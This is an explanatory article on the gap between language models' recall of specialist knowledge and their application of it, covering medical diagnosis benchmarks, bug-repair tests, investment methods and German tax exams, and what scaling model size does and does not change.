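# Why language models recall specialist knowledge but fail applied problems, and what model size changes

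## What it means for a model to know a concept and to apply it

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. Many can correctly define the concepts of a specialist field but fail to apply them to practical problems. Researchers have reported this gap in medicine, law and finance, though its size varies considerably between models and tests.

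Acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas, is a convenient example because doctors diagnose it by a short rule. The Turkish Society of Gastroenterology's consensus report (2024) lists three criteria: typical abdominal pain, a blood level of amylase or lipase (both enzymes) more than three times the normal level, and supporting signs on a scan. A patient who meets any two has the disease. A one-line exam question can test this knowledge by asking which blood result supports a diagnosis of acute pancreatitis and offering raised lipase among four options, so the model only has to recognize the right answer.

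A patient may come to an emergency department with abdominal pain and vomiting before anyone has mentioned the pancreas. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tests models on cases like this, using the records of 2,400 real patients who each had one of four causes of abdominal pain. The model starts with only the history of the illness. It must request a physical examination, particular blood tests and scans, and decide when it has enough information to name a diagnosis. One of the models tested, a version of Meta's Llama 2 called Open Assistant, requested the pancreas enzymes in only 56.5% of the pancreatitis cases. Open Assistant is several generations old, so its result is poor evidence about current models, but any model given such a case must still choose to test for the enzyme that the exam question names. Patients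 also don't always match the textbook. By the Turkish society's figures, the classic pain that spreads to the back occurs in 40–70% of cases.

### Basic terms

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models ranging from 2 billion to 671 billion parameters. The smallest can run on a laptop.

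Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts the next piece of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to improve later predictions. Most of what a model can state without looking it up comes from this stage.

Post-training is training after pretraining that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason through problems or act. A model without it may contain many facts but be unable to attempt a task. Hager and colleagues had to leave two specialist medical models out of their patient simulation because the models had not been trained to follow new instructions.

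Thinking is text that a model writes before its final answer. A user can prompt for it by asking the model to work step by step, or a developer can train the model to produce it.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements on many models, for how performance changes with parameters, training data or computation. Developers use scaling laws to forecast a large model's performance before paying to train it. They usually forecast its average error in predicting text, and a steady fall in that error does not guarantee an equal improvement in diagnosing patients.

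### Knowing that, knowing how, and Bloom's levels

The usual names for stating a rule and being able to use it, "knowing that" and "knowing how", come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagined a chess player who memorises every rule and maxim a stronger player can teach and can repeat them all, but still plays badly. The pupil knows that certain moves are good but does not know how to play. Ryle also argued that skill cannot consist in consulting facts before acting. Choosing the right fact and applying it sensibly also takes skill, so a person would have to consult more facts to do that, and so on without end. He returned to the subject in *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

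Most academic philosophers have since held that the two kinds of knowledge are largely independent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. Navarro's *Knowing how to* (2021) traces the current debate to two dissenters, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a form of knowing that something is true, roughly that a particular method is a way to do it. The debate leaves open what a language model lacks when it fails to request lipase. It may lack a skill, or it may lack one more fact, that pain of this sort calls for this test, which a training text could supply.

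Psychologists call the two kinds declarative and procedural knowledge. In John Anderson's 1983 theory of skill, as Chen and Qu summarise it in *InvestPhilBench* (2026), declarative knowledge consists of propositions, procedural knowledge consists of if-then rules, and practice builds the rules out of the propositions. For example, a medical student learns that lipase rises in pancreatitis. After seeing enough patients, the student has something closer to a rule: if the pain is high in the abdomen and spreads to the back, order a lipase test. Chen and Qu add their own inference that models trained on text cannot reliably acquire such rules, because acquiring them requires practice. But post-training can include practice on problems with feedback, so this inference needs separate evidence.

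In 1956, a committee of educators led by Benjamin Bloom sorted the aims of teaching into six levels, known as Bloom's taxonomy: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. In 2001, Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl renamed and reordered them as remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Working out what is wrong with the patient belongs at a higher level than naming the enzyme, which belongs at the lowest.

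Researchers borrow these schemes partly because professional education already follows them, so exams, textbooks and case records are roughly sorted this way. Zhou and colleagues modelled three levels of test on medical school, internship and residency. In *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the declarative–procedural distinction to training data. They separated medical text with no patient in it from text built around patients, and compared models trained on different mixtures of the two.

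But Ryle, Anderson and Bloom wrote about people, and an examiner can assume that a person who can recite the rule for pancreatitis can also see that a number is above a printed limit. Hager and colleagues tested whether their models could do this by giving them each blood result with its normal range. The best of the three models recognised high results as high only 77.2% of the time. A ranking of human abilities from easy to hard may therefore be in the wrong order for models, and a model that passes at one level may still fail at a lower one.

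The word "know" has the same difficulty. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) asks what, if anything, these systems know, given that a neural network contains no explicit rules to read off. Budding proposes using the philosophical notion of tacit knowledge to identify meaningful structure inside a model. Experimenters more often define knowledge by behaviour, so they can proceed without settling the philosophical question.

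### From a stored fact to finished work

We can divide the path from a fact in the training text to a correct diagnosis of a patient into at least five steps: encoding, recall, combination, procedure and action. This division makes analysis easier, but a model's internal computation may not follow the steps in this order or keep them separate.

A fact is encoded if the model's parameters store it, whether or not a question can bring it out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests for encoding by giving a model the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared. The model then either continues the sentence or answers a question about it. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable attempts at either task are correct. The test is run with thinking switched off, because the model might otherwise work out the answer instead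 of reproducing it. In the pancreatitis example, a model with an encoding failure has not stored the link between lipase and the disease, so it might order a general set of blood tests and overlook the lipase test.

Recall means producing a stored fact when asked for it directly. Calderon and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the model to pass the same threshold on each of four questions, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. Direction matters in a clinic because a textbook goes from the disease to its signs, while a doctor starts from the signs. A model with a recall failure could complete a textbook paragraph on pancreatitis but fail to name the disease when asked what a high lipase level suggests.

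Combination means joining two or more facts to reach an answer, and a question that requires it is called a multi-hop question. Suppose the patient has typical pain and a lipase level of 640, and the upper limit of normal is 160. The model must work out that 640 is four times the limit, which is more than the required three, that the pain counts as a second criterion, and that two criteria are enough. A model could state each of these points separately and still wait for a scan before making the diagnosis, even though the rule does not require one.

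Procedure means knowing what to do and in what order. A model that fails at this would reach the right diagnosis if given the findings, but it does not gather them. It diagnoses a stomach complaint from the history alone, or orders a scan but never the enzyme test.

Action is the last step, in which the model turns a correct judgement into a matching output. A model that fails at this step might write in its thinking that the patient probably has pancreatitis, then recommend an antacid and discharge. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that, in a test of cancer-treatment decisions, models named the right next step in their reasoning but departed from it in their final decision on between 3.1% and 9.1% of items, depending on the model.

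All five failures can produce the same wrong diagnosis. Calderon and colleagues point out that an accuracy score cannot distinguish failures of encoding from failures of recall, and the same is true of failures at later steps. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a further ambiguity in emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. A model that sends a seriously ill patient home may have misjudged the illness, or it may have judged the risk correctly but given too much weight to avoiding needless referrals, and its default behaviour does not show which. A badly built test can also produce a wrong answer when no step has failed.

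Correct answers need similar care, since a model that guesses among five options will be right a fifth of the time. Zhou and colleagues correct for this with normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Normalised accuracy is 0% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect score. A model that answers 60% of five-option questions correctly has a normalised accuracy of 50%. The normalised figure is easier to compare with a score from open-ended diagnosis, where lucky guesses are rare.

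To find the step that failed, an experimenter has to vary the task and see where performance breaks down.

| Step | Follow-up test | Result that points to this step |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Stop a guideline passage just before the word "lipase" | The model cannot complete it |
| Recall | Ask directly which enzyme rises, and which disease a high level suggests | It completes the passage but misses the questions |
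| Combination | Supply the pain, the lipase level and its normal range | It answers the single questions but misses the diagnosis |
| Procedure | Supply only the history and let the model request tests | It diagnoses from full findings but does not request the enzymes |
| Action | Compare the thinking with the final answer | The thinking reaches pancreatitis and the answer does not |

None of these tests is conclusive. A model may complete a passage by guessing well, and its written reasoning may not fully reflect how it reached the answer.

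### Why model size bears on the question

If a small model never requests a lipase test because it lacks the relevant fact, a larger model should fix the problem, because more parameters can store more facts. If the small model already stores the fact but lacks a procedure for using it, extra storage may change little, and the remedy would be different post-training or more thinking before the answer. Calderon and colleagues make the same distinction between encoding failures, which call for larger models or broader training data, and recall failures, which call for better use of stored facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, they found that encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

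But a larger model may combine facts better as well as store more of them, so an improvement with size does not prove that the smaller model lacked the facts. Failures that persist in a large model are somewhat more informative if the experimenter has checked that the model stores the facts. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) meets that condition by teaching models new facts and confirming that they can repeat them. Larger models in that study still had a gap between repeating the facts and using them.

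Another problem is that models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. Zhou and colleagues list the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 as both trained on about 15 trillion pieces of text, so comparing them isolates the effect of size fairly well. Comparing Google's first Gemma models isolates it less well, because the 7-billion-parameter version trained on twice as much text as the 2-billion one. Other pairs, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, are the same size. Both have 671 billion parameters, but R1 has additional post-training for thinking, so a difference between them cannot come from the parameter count. Developers of many frontier models, the most capable at a given date, do not publish parameter counts, which makes such comparisons impossible. The firmest evidence on size therefore comes from families of openly released models, whose largest members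 are usually less capable than frontier models.

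## Medical knowledge and clinical problems across model sizes

MultiCogEval, a medical test built by Zhou and colleagues, allows an unusually thorough comparison of small and large models from the same families. The researchers tested 32 general-purpose models from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, GPT and DeepSeek) and eight models with additional medical training. The models answered exam questions, then reworked versions of those questions, and then diagnosed patients from hospital records. The researchers matched the diseases across the three tasks so that a drop in score would reflect a change in the task, not the topic.

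### Three tasks about the same diseases

The exam questions come from two collections. MedQA supplies 795 five-option questions from the United States medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA supplies 2,816 four-option questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medicine. Some questions test a single fact, such as the stage of the malaria parasite's life cycle at which a preventive drug acts. Others describe a patient. In one MedQA question, a 25-year-old man has had worsening pain in his left shoulder for three years, and the model must pick the enzyme that he probably lacks. Questions like this require some application, so the exam score reflects more than recall.

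Zhou and colleagues turned each exam question into six new ones, two in each of three formats:

- **Statement checking.** The model reads that the man lacks a particular enzyme and judges whether this is correct.
- **Two-step correction.** The model reads that "Alice" chose a certain option. It must judge her answer and, if she is wrong, give the right one.
- **Answer existence.** The model must decide whether the right answer is anywhere in the list of options. In half of these questions, a plausible wrong answer has replaced it.

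The hospital cases come from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from a Boston hospital. The researchers used software to find the diseases mentioned in the exam questions, then searched the database for admissions with one of those diseases as the main discharge diagnosis. They took at most 100 admissions per disease, which gave 2,176 cases of 42 diseases. The model works through each case step by step, as in Hager and colleagues' simulation.

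This procedure matches exam questions to hospital cases by disease, even when they require different facts. An exam question may ask which enzyme is missing in a disease, while the hospital case depends on which scan reveals that disease. A model that passes the question and fails the case may lack the fact about the scan, so it has not necessarily failed to apply a fact it had already recalled.

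To compare the tasks, Zhou and colleagues use normalised accuracy, which requires a guessing rate for each one. The rate is 1/5 for MedQA, 1/4 for MedMCQA and 1/2 for statement checking and answer existence. Two-step correction is harder to handle, because a model that always agrees with Alice would be right whenever she is. Suppose a question has N options and a guessing model agrees with Alice with probability p. When Alice is right, the model is right with probability p. When she is wrong, the model must reject her answer and then pick the correct one of the other N − 1 options, so it is right with probability (1 − p)/(N − 1). If the questions on which Alice is right carry a weight of α, the expected score is:

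αp + (1 − α)(1 − p)/(N − 1)

The researchers set α to 1/N, the only weight at which p cancels out, so the score from guessing is 1/N regardless of how the model tends to guess. They set the guessing rate for hospital cases to zero because the model can name any disease.

### How much larger models gain

The two Llama 3 models in the table below trained on equal amounts of text, as did the two Qwen2.5 models, so size should explain most of the difference within each pair. The last column gives the share of the smaller model's missing points that the larger model makes up. For example, Llama3-8B is 62.7 points short of a perfect exam score, and Llama3-70B makes up 26.4 of them, or 42%.

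| Models and task | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain in points | Ratio | Share of missing points made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B), MedQA exam | 37.3 | 63.7 | 26.4 | 1.7 | 42% |
| Llama 3, reworked MedQA | 11.5 | 41.8 | 30.3 | 3.6 | 34% |
| Llama 3, hospital cases | 10.5 | 17.8 | 7.3 | 1.7 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B, 72B), MedQA exam | 42.9 | 67.8 | 25.0 | 1.6 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, reworked MedQA | 27.0 | 49.5 | 22.5 | 1.8 | 31% |
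| Qwen2.5, hospital cases | 9.5 | 16.1 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 7% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that size matters more at the higher levels. They compare the models on a logarithmic scale, which shows ratios, and by that measure their conclusion holds for the reworked questions in both families. When gains are measured in points, it holds for Llama 3 but not for Qwen2.5. Llama 2 and the two earlier generations of Qwen also gained fewer points on the reworked MedQA questions than on the exam. On the hospital cases, the ratios are about the same as on the exam, but the gains in points are far smaller. Size matters less for application in every row when gains are measured as the share of the smaller model's missing points that the larger model makes up.

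There is no single correct scale for measuring improvement. A ratio can be large because the smaller model started near zero, while a hospital choosing between two models would care more about how many additional patients the larger one diagnoses correctly. These data therefore don't support the general claim that applying knowledge depends more on model size than recalling it does. They show that making the models roughly ten times larger improved results on all three tasks but still left both families below 18 on the hospital cases.

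Llama 3's unusual gain on the reworked questions comes mostly from two-step correction, where the score rises from 6.8 to 62.9. The average across the other two formats rises from 13.8 to 31.3, a smaller gain than on the exam. The 8-billion-parameter model was probably not too small for two-step correction, since Llama3-Med42-8B, a version of the same model with additional medical training, scored 40.5 on it.

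Models with similar exam scores could also differ widely on the later tasks. Llama2-70B and Llama3-8B scored about 38 and 37 on the MedQA exam. Llama2-70B, the older model, scored nearly twice as high on the reworked questions (20.9 against 11.5), but Llama3-8B scored twice as high on the hospital cases (10.5 against 5.2). A larger model sometimes did worse than a smaller one from the same family. Microsoft's Phi-3 scored 7.7 on the hospital cases with 7 billion parameters and 3.9 with 14 billion, although the larger version had the better exam score.

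Size predicted performance even less when researchers compared different model families. *HIVMedQA* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on open-ended questions about HIV care. Eight were open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The developers of the other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have not disclosed their sizes. Eleven questions covered basic facts such as how HIV spreads, ten described simple cases, and 21 described complex cases from the later stages of the US medical licensing exam. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with an expert's and graded it from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including knowledge recall and reasoning.

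MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, beat all four models with 70 billion or more. NVLM, with 72 billion, did no better than Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. But the Llama models improved steadily with size. Their reasoning grade rose from 1.83 at 1 billion parameters to 3.17 at 8 billion and 3.68 at 70 billion, and their recall grade rose from 2.13 to 3.66 to 4.21. These three models come from slightly different releases, so size may not explain all of the improvement. Between 8 billion and 70 billion, recall improved by 0.55 and reasoning by 0.51, so there is no sign that size helped reasoning more than recall.

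Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues also found that the models scored higher on recall (4.06 on average, excluding the smallest model) than on reasoning (3.59). Part of this difference may come from the grader. When the researchers had GPT-4o grade reworded versions of the experts' answers, it gave them 4.93 for recall and 4.73 for reasoning. Each answer received both grades, so the study did not test whether a model could state a fact in one answer and use it in another.

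### Why the scores fall

The average for the reworked questions combines very different scores. DeepSeek-V3 scored 72.1 on the exam questions, 67.4 on two-step correction, 53.7 on statement checking and 6.3 on answer existence. A normalised score of 6.3 on answer existence means the model was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The other leading models in Zhou and colleagues' comparison showed the same pattern, and none without thinking scored above 30 on answer existence.

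Two-step correction adds a step to the exam question but lowers the model's score only slightly. In an ordinary exam question, the model can pick the most plausible option without determining whether it is right. Answer existence removes that help, because the model must judge the best remaining option against some standard of its own to detect that the right answer is missing. Doctors have to do this too, since patients don't come with a list of possible diagnoses. But a model that is too biased toward answering "yes, the answer is here" would also score near zero, even if its medical knowledge were good.

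The hospital score drops for a different reason. Zhou and colleagues weight each correct diagnosis by the share of the patient's recorded tests that the model requested, so DeepSeek-V3 scored 19.4 even though it named the right disease in 53.6% of cases. If a patient's record contains 20 tests, a model that requests six of them, including lipase, and correctly diagnoses pancreatitis would earn roughly 0.3 for the case instead of 1.

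If a model guesses diagnoses from the history, this scoring rule exposes that weakness. But it also penalizes models for leaving out tests that doctors ordered as routine or to monitor treatment, because hospital records include those tests too. The models were told to request tests only when necessary for the diagnosis, so following this instruction could lower their scores. The rule can also reverse or hide differences in accuracy between models. Llama3-70B was right in only 38.1% of cases, far behind DeepSeek-V3, but it requested more of the recorded tests and scored almost the same, at 18.1.

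Doctors' scores fell as well. Four licensed clinicians with three to eight years of experience answered a sample of 100 questions. They were right on 68.8% of the exam questions and 54.2% of the reworked ones, and scored 23.5% on the hospital cases. The comparison with the models is rough, because the sample included only 20 hospital cases and these figures are ordinary percentages. Even so, the doctors' results show that some of the fall comes from harder tasks and stricter marking, which affect people too, and not from a defect peculiar to language models.

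### What medical training and thinking changed

Additional medical training helped most with exams. At 8 billion parameters, Med42's training raised Llama 3's MedQA score from 37.3 to 46.4, but its score on the hospital cases only from 10.5 to 11.2. At 70 billion parameters, the two medical versions of Llama 3 scored 12.4 and 10.4 on the hospital cases, below the original's 17.8. Two other medical models scored close to zero because they repeated the instructions or wrote irrelevant text. These failures to follow instructions show little about whether the models had the necessary medical knowledge. A later section considers whether training on different text, such as patient records, would help more than training on textbooks.

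Thinking brought a larger improvement. Zhou and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model of the same size. R1 scored 9.8 points higher on the exam questions, 23.1 on the reworked questions and 7.1 on the hospital cases. More than half of the gain on the reworked questions came from the answer existence format, where the score rose from 6.3 to 45.3. V3's size therefore did not prevent a higher score on that format.

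OpenAI's o3-mini, a thinking model, outscored GPT-4o-mini by 22.3 points on the exam and 26.8 on the reworked questions, but by only 1.3 on the hospital cases. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so this pair is weaker evidence than the DeepSeek models. Still, o3-mini's results suggest that thinking alone does not close the gap. It scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on the exam (81.3 to 72.1) but lower on the hospital cases (15.1 to 19.4).

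### Whether the gap persists in newer models

All of these models are at least a year and a half old. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader picture up to August 2025, based on a review of 39 medical benchmarks. It classes 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84–90% on the knowledge tests and 45–69% on the practice tests.

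These ranges suggest a gap but do not measure it. The scores come from different tests, models and marking schemes, so Gong and colleagues did not pool them. For example, one practice score is the share of tasks a model completed in a simulated records system, and another is the share of points it earned under doctors' marking criteria. The review's classification is also debatable, because it counts a set of questions from the Swedish medical licensing exam as a test of practice but similar exams from other countries as tests of knowledge. The review also gives top scores of 0.912 for safety and 0.861 for effectiveness on one of its practice tests, well above the range in its summary.

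A study of dentistry gives stronger evidence because it tested the same models on each task and then varied the information they received. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in late 2025. The models answered 4,258 exam questions in English and Chinese, then 205 open-ended questions about clinical guidelines. They then interviewed simulated patients, played by another language model using 118 real case reports, and wrote a management plan for each. The leading models scored 0.90–0.95 on the exam and about 0.50 after the interviews.

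The researchers then gave each model the full case at the start, so that it had only to write the plan.

| Model | Guideline questions | Plan after interviewing the patient | Plan from the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGPT | 0.751 | 0.503 | 0.747 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.697 | 0.494 | 0.706 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.664 | 0.387 | 0.662 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.539 | 0.351 | 0.692 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 0.615 | 0.306 | 0.602 |
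| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.618 | 0.222 | 0.581 |

When the models were given the full case instead of having to ask for the details, they wrote much better plans, and the average score rose from 0.38 to 0.67, about the same as on the guideline questions. So most of the loss in the interviews came from failing to obtain the patient's details or keep track of them. This is mainly a failure of procedure, as defined in the first section.

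Ma and colleagues also tried supplying medical facts by letting the models search guideline text. This raised the average by 0.07 on the guideline questions but by only 0.05 in the interviews, where Baichuan-M2 did slightly worse with the text. Supplying the patient's details had raised the average by 0.29. Missing medical facts therefore explain little of the difference between the interviews and the full cases.

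Some of the researchers work for Medlinker, the company behind MedGPT, so MedGPT's first place needs independent confirmation. The effect of supplying the full case is less doubtful on these grounds because it appears in all six models. Model size does not explain the ranking, since Baichuan-M2, with 32 billion parameters, did better in the interviews than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which is many times larger.

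But models can lose points even when they are given all the information they need. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi-K3, in Chinese. The models scored 0.975–0.997 on 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines. They scored only 0.292–0.658 on 852 short scenarios that stated the clinical question and supplied every detail needed to answer it. On 365 real laboratory reports, where they also had to notice what the problem was, they scored 0.182–0.447.

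For the laboratory reports, Zhao and colleagues marked each stage separately. On average, the models earned 77.0% of the points for identifying the relevant information, 39.2% for calculations, 16.5% for matching the findings to published evidence, 36.6% for applying the evidence and 16.0% for recommending what to do next. The matching score was low partly because a model had to state the medical rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, when the instructions only asked it to interpret the case. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion and lose the points for not citing anything. Every model scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it, which would be odd if each stage depended on success at the previous one.

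The results on recommendations are harder to dismiss, because doctors routinely propose the next test or treatment. But Zhao and colleagues warn against attributing the differences between levels to difficulty alone. The multiple-choice questions named the guideline in question, while the scenarios required written answers with many separately marked points. Longer answers tended to score higher, by about 0.058 per additional 1,000 characters. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

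Results also varied greatly by disease. The models scored from 0.667 to 0.861 on acute pancreatitis and from 0.050 to 0.658 on one form of drug-induced liver injury. Each disease had only a few cases, but the variation makes it unlikely that a single number can describe the gap for medicine as a whole.

### Frontier models on realistic cases in late 2026

By September 2026, the best models could usually name the right disease in a simulated consultation. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians. In each case, the model could question a simulated patient and order tests, with a limit of 32 turns. To pass, it had to make the right diagnosis, ask about every topic on the clinicians' list, carry out every required action and respect any restrictions on those actions. Claude Opus 5 made the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but passed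 only 29.4%, which was still the highest pass rate of any model.

The strictness of this rule accounts for part of the difference. A typical case has four required topics and five required actions. A model that had a 90% chance of completing each one, independently, would complete all nine only 39% of the time. Opus 5 also appears weaker on actions than on topics. It asked about 89.9% of the required topics on average, but completed all the required actions in only 44.1% of cases, leaving out a test, a referral or another step in the rest.

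This gap between diagnosis and action varies between models, possibly because of their size. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic sells as a less capable alternative to Opus 5, was 3.3 percentage points behind Opus 5 in diagnosis but 20.1 points behind in completing the required actions. But Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, and the two models may also differ in training. More capable models did not always complete more of the required actions. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra diagnosed more cases correctly than the older GPT-5.4 (87.4% against 80.2%) but completed the required actions less often (39.3% against 53.2%).

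Fang and colleagues also found that conversation helped one model and harmed another. They compared the full consultation, in which the model could order tests, with a version in which it had to diagnose from the patient's history alone, given at the start. GPT-5.4 was 12.9 percentage points more accurate in the consultation, while DeepSeek-v4-pro was 34.5 points less accurate. In the dental study, every model did better with the full case, but the full cases contained everything the simulated patient knew, and the task was to write a plan. Whether a model gains from an interactive task depends on both what it can find out by asking and how well it asks.

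A model may also handle information badly once it has it. In *VeriDx* (2026), frontier models made plausible diagnoses when they received all the clinical information at once but did substantially worse when they had to reason in stages, even though each stage contained enough information for a sound judgement. The models often listed too many possible diseases and failed to narrow the list when new evidence arrived.

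Models score much lower on cases that doctors choose for their difficulty. For *ClinEdge* (2026), medical professionals selected 32 real cases, each with a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching. The best of seven systems passed eight, and all seven failed the same eleven, often because they missed the same finding on a scan. These failures may therefore reflect trouble reading images more than trouble applying medical concepts. Because the cases were selected to be hard, the pass rate does not measure how well the systems would perform in ordinary practice.

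Comparisons with doctors are more favourable to the models. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) asked ten models to reconstruct a patient's list of diagnoses from long, artificial medical records. The best model scored 0.73 on a measure that gives serious conditions more weight. On a matched subset of patients, this equalled the average score of seven physicians, although the best physician scored 0.89. When summarising a record, the models missed about half of the clinically relevant findings.

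In October 2026, Microsoft reported a much larger advantage over doctors. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the company's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases that it worked through step by step. 字母榜's Chinese news article *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) gives the accuracy as about 83% for the system and 36% for the physicians, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physicians could look things up, but they would normally refer such patients to specialists, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they perform with their usual patients.

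The system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of three possible diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the work. In an example from the study, a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve disease, ordered several tests and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. Dividing the work among five roles gave the model a procedure for using medical knowledge without adding parameters.

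## Exam questions and working tasks in other professions

Results from other professions are mixed. Language models that could fix a familiar bug usually failed to fix one with the same cause in another real project. In teaching, diet advice and stroke care, questions meant to demand more thought were sometimes easier for the models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations but completed fewer than half of a set of professional projects. Few of these studies test knowledge and its use on the same material, as Zhou and colleagues tried to do in medicine, so most cannot directly measure the gap between the two.

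### Repairing familiar and unfamiliar bugs

Program repair is a convenient test because a computer can check the results. A repair system receives faulty code and tests that the corrected code must pass, and uses a language model to write the correction. In *BloomAPR*, Ma, Shin and colleagues (2025) took 217 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of bugs in real Java programs, and made several less familiar versions of them. They named the versions after four of Bloom's levels. The ranges below cover 12 combinations of two repair systems and six models.

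| Level | What the system had to repair | Share of bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | The original bug | 54–83% |
| Understand | The same bug, with meaningless codes as names in the program | 22–58% |
| Understand | The same bug, with reworded names | 28–56% |
| Apply | A similar bug in a short, newly written program | 72–94% |
| Analyse | A bug with the same cause in a different real project | 3–23% |

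One of the original bugs makes a program misread numbers in scientific notation, such as "1e0". For the Apply version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a short new program that fails in a similar way. For the Analyse version, GPT-4o inserted a bug with the same cause into another project, where the surrounding code looks quite different.

Memory probably helped the models fix the original bugs. The newest models could rebuild a whole function from a fragment without internet access. The public training data of StarCoder2, an open model with 15 billion parameters, include the Defects4J projects. StarCoder2 also had the highest rate of fixes identical to the developers' own (23%), although Llama 3.1, another of the six models, has 70 billion parameters. Having seen the answers may therefore matter more than model size on a well-known test.

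Changing the names does not change what a program does, so a system that relied only on the program's logic would repair the bug as often as before. The lower scores show that the models relied partly on names, but not why. Familiar names may have helped them remember the published fix, or meaningful names may have helped them work out what the code was for, as they do for human programmers. Some of the reworded names were also misleading.

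In the revised version of BloomAPR, the systems generally did better at the Apply level than on the original bugs. Their scores fell sharply when the researchers renamed the code or moved the bug to another real project. *DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) cites BloomAPR for the opposite Apply result, a fall from 81% at the Remember level to 43% at the Apply level.

Each Apply bug sits in one short file, so the system has little to search. In a real project, it must also work out which parts of the unfamiliar code matter. The models could therefore make this kind of repair, but they often failed to recognise when it was needed or to fit it to the surrounding code. Some of the difficulty also comes from the repair systems. In a second experiment, with 190 bugs from another collection, the pattern was similar, but the scores depended on how much of the project's code the system could see. Neither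 experiment isolates the effect of size, because no two models differ only in number of parameters.

### Investment methods and German tax law

Following a professional method can require stopping early. Chen and Qu's benchmark, InvestPhilBench, tests whether models know and can use the methods of nine well-known investors. They describe Warren Buffett's method as a sequence of six checks, starting with whether he understands the type of business. Buffett has said that he does not understand drug companies, so a model applying his method to one should reject the investment at the first check. If it goes on to discuss the company's share price and profits, it may be using sound financial concepts, but it is no longer following his method.

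Chen and Qu scored the answers with a composite of five automated quality measures and, separately, by the share of the method's steps that the model reconstructed correctly. When the questions asked models to set out a method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a composite score of 0.932 out of 1, but the frontier models got only about 77% of the steps right. When the questions asked them to apply a method to a new situation, they got 57–62% right. A fluent account of a method can therefore still be missing steps, and the models seem to miss more steps when they have to apply the method.

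Chen and Qu stress that this evidence is preliminary. Different language models graded different answers, which makes the scores harder to compare. In an earlier pilot, scores fell 16 points from questions about facts to questions about methods, but in the larger test the composite score rose slightly. The composite score agrees only moderately well with human experts, with a correlation of 0.72 on 100 answers. The two cheaper Gemini models in the study did much worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but their developer has not published their sizes.

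A test on German tax law covers a much wider range of known model sizes. *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteuerEx, a benchmark of 115 questions from tax exams at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. A good answer cites the right legal provision, builds an argument from it and often calculates an amount of tax. Another language model scores the answer against each statement in an expert's solution, so a partly correct answer earns some credit.

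| Model | Parameters | Share of exam points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 19% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 11% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 23% |
| Small-SteuerLLM (trained on tax law) | 10 billion | 16% |
| SteuerLLM (trained on tax law) | 28 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 39% |

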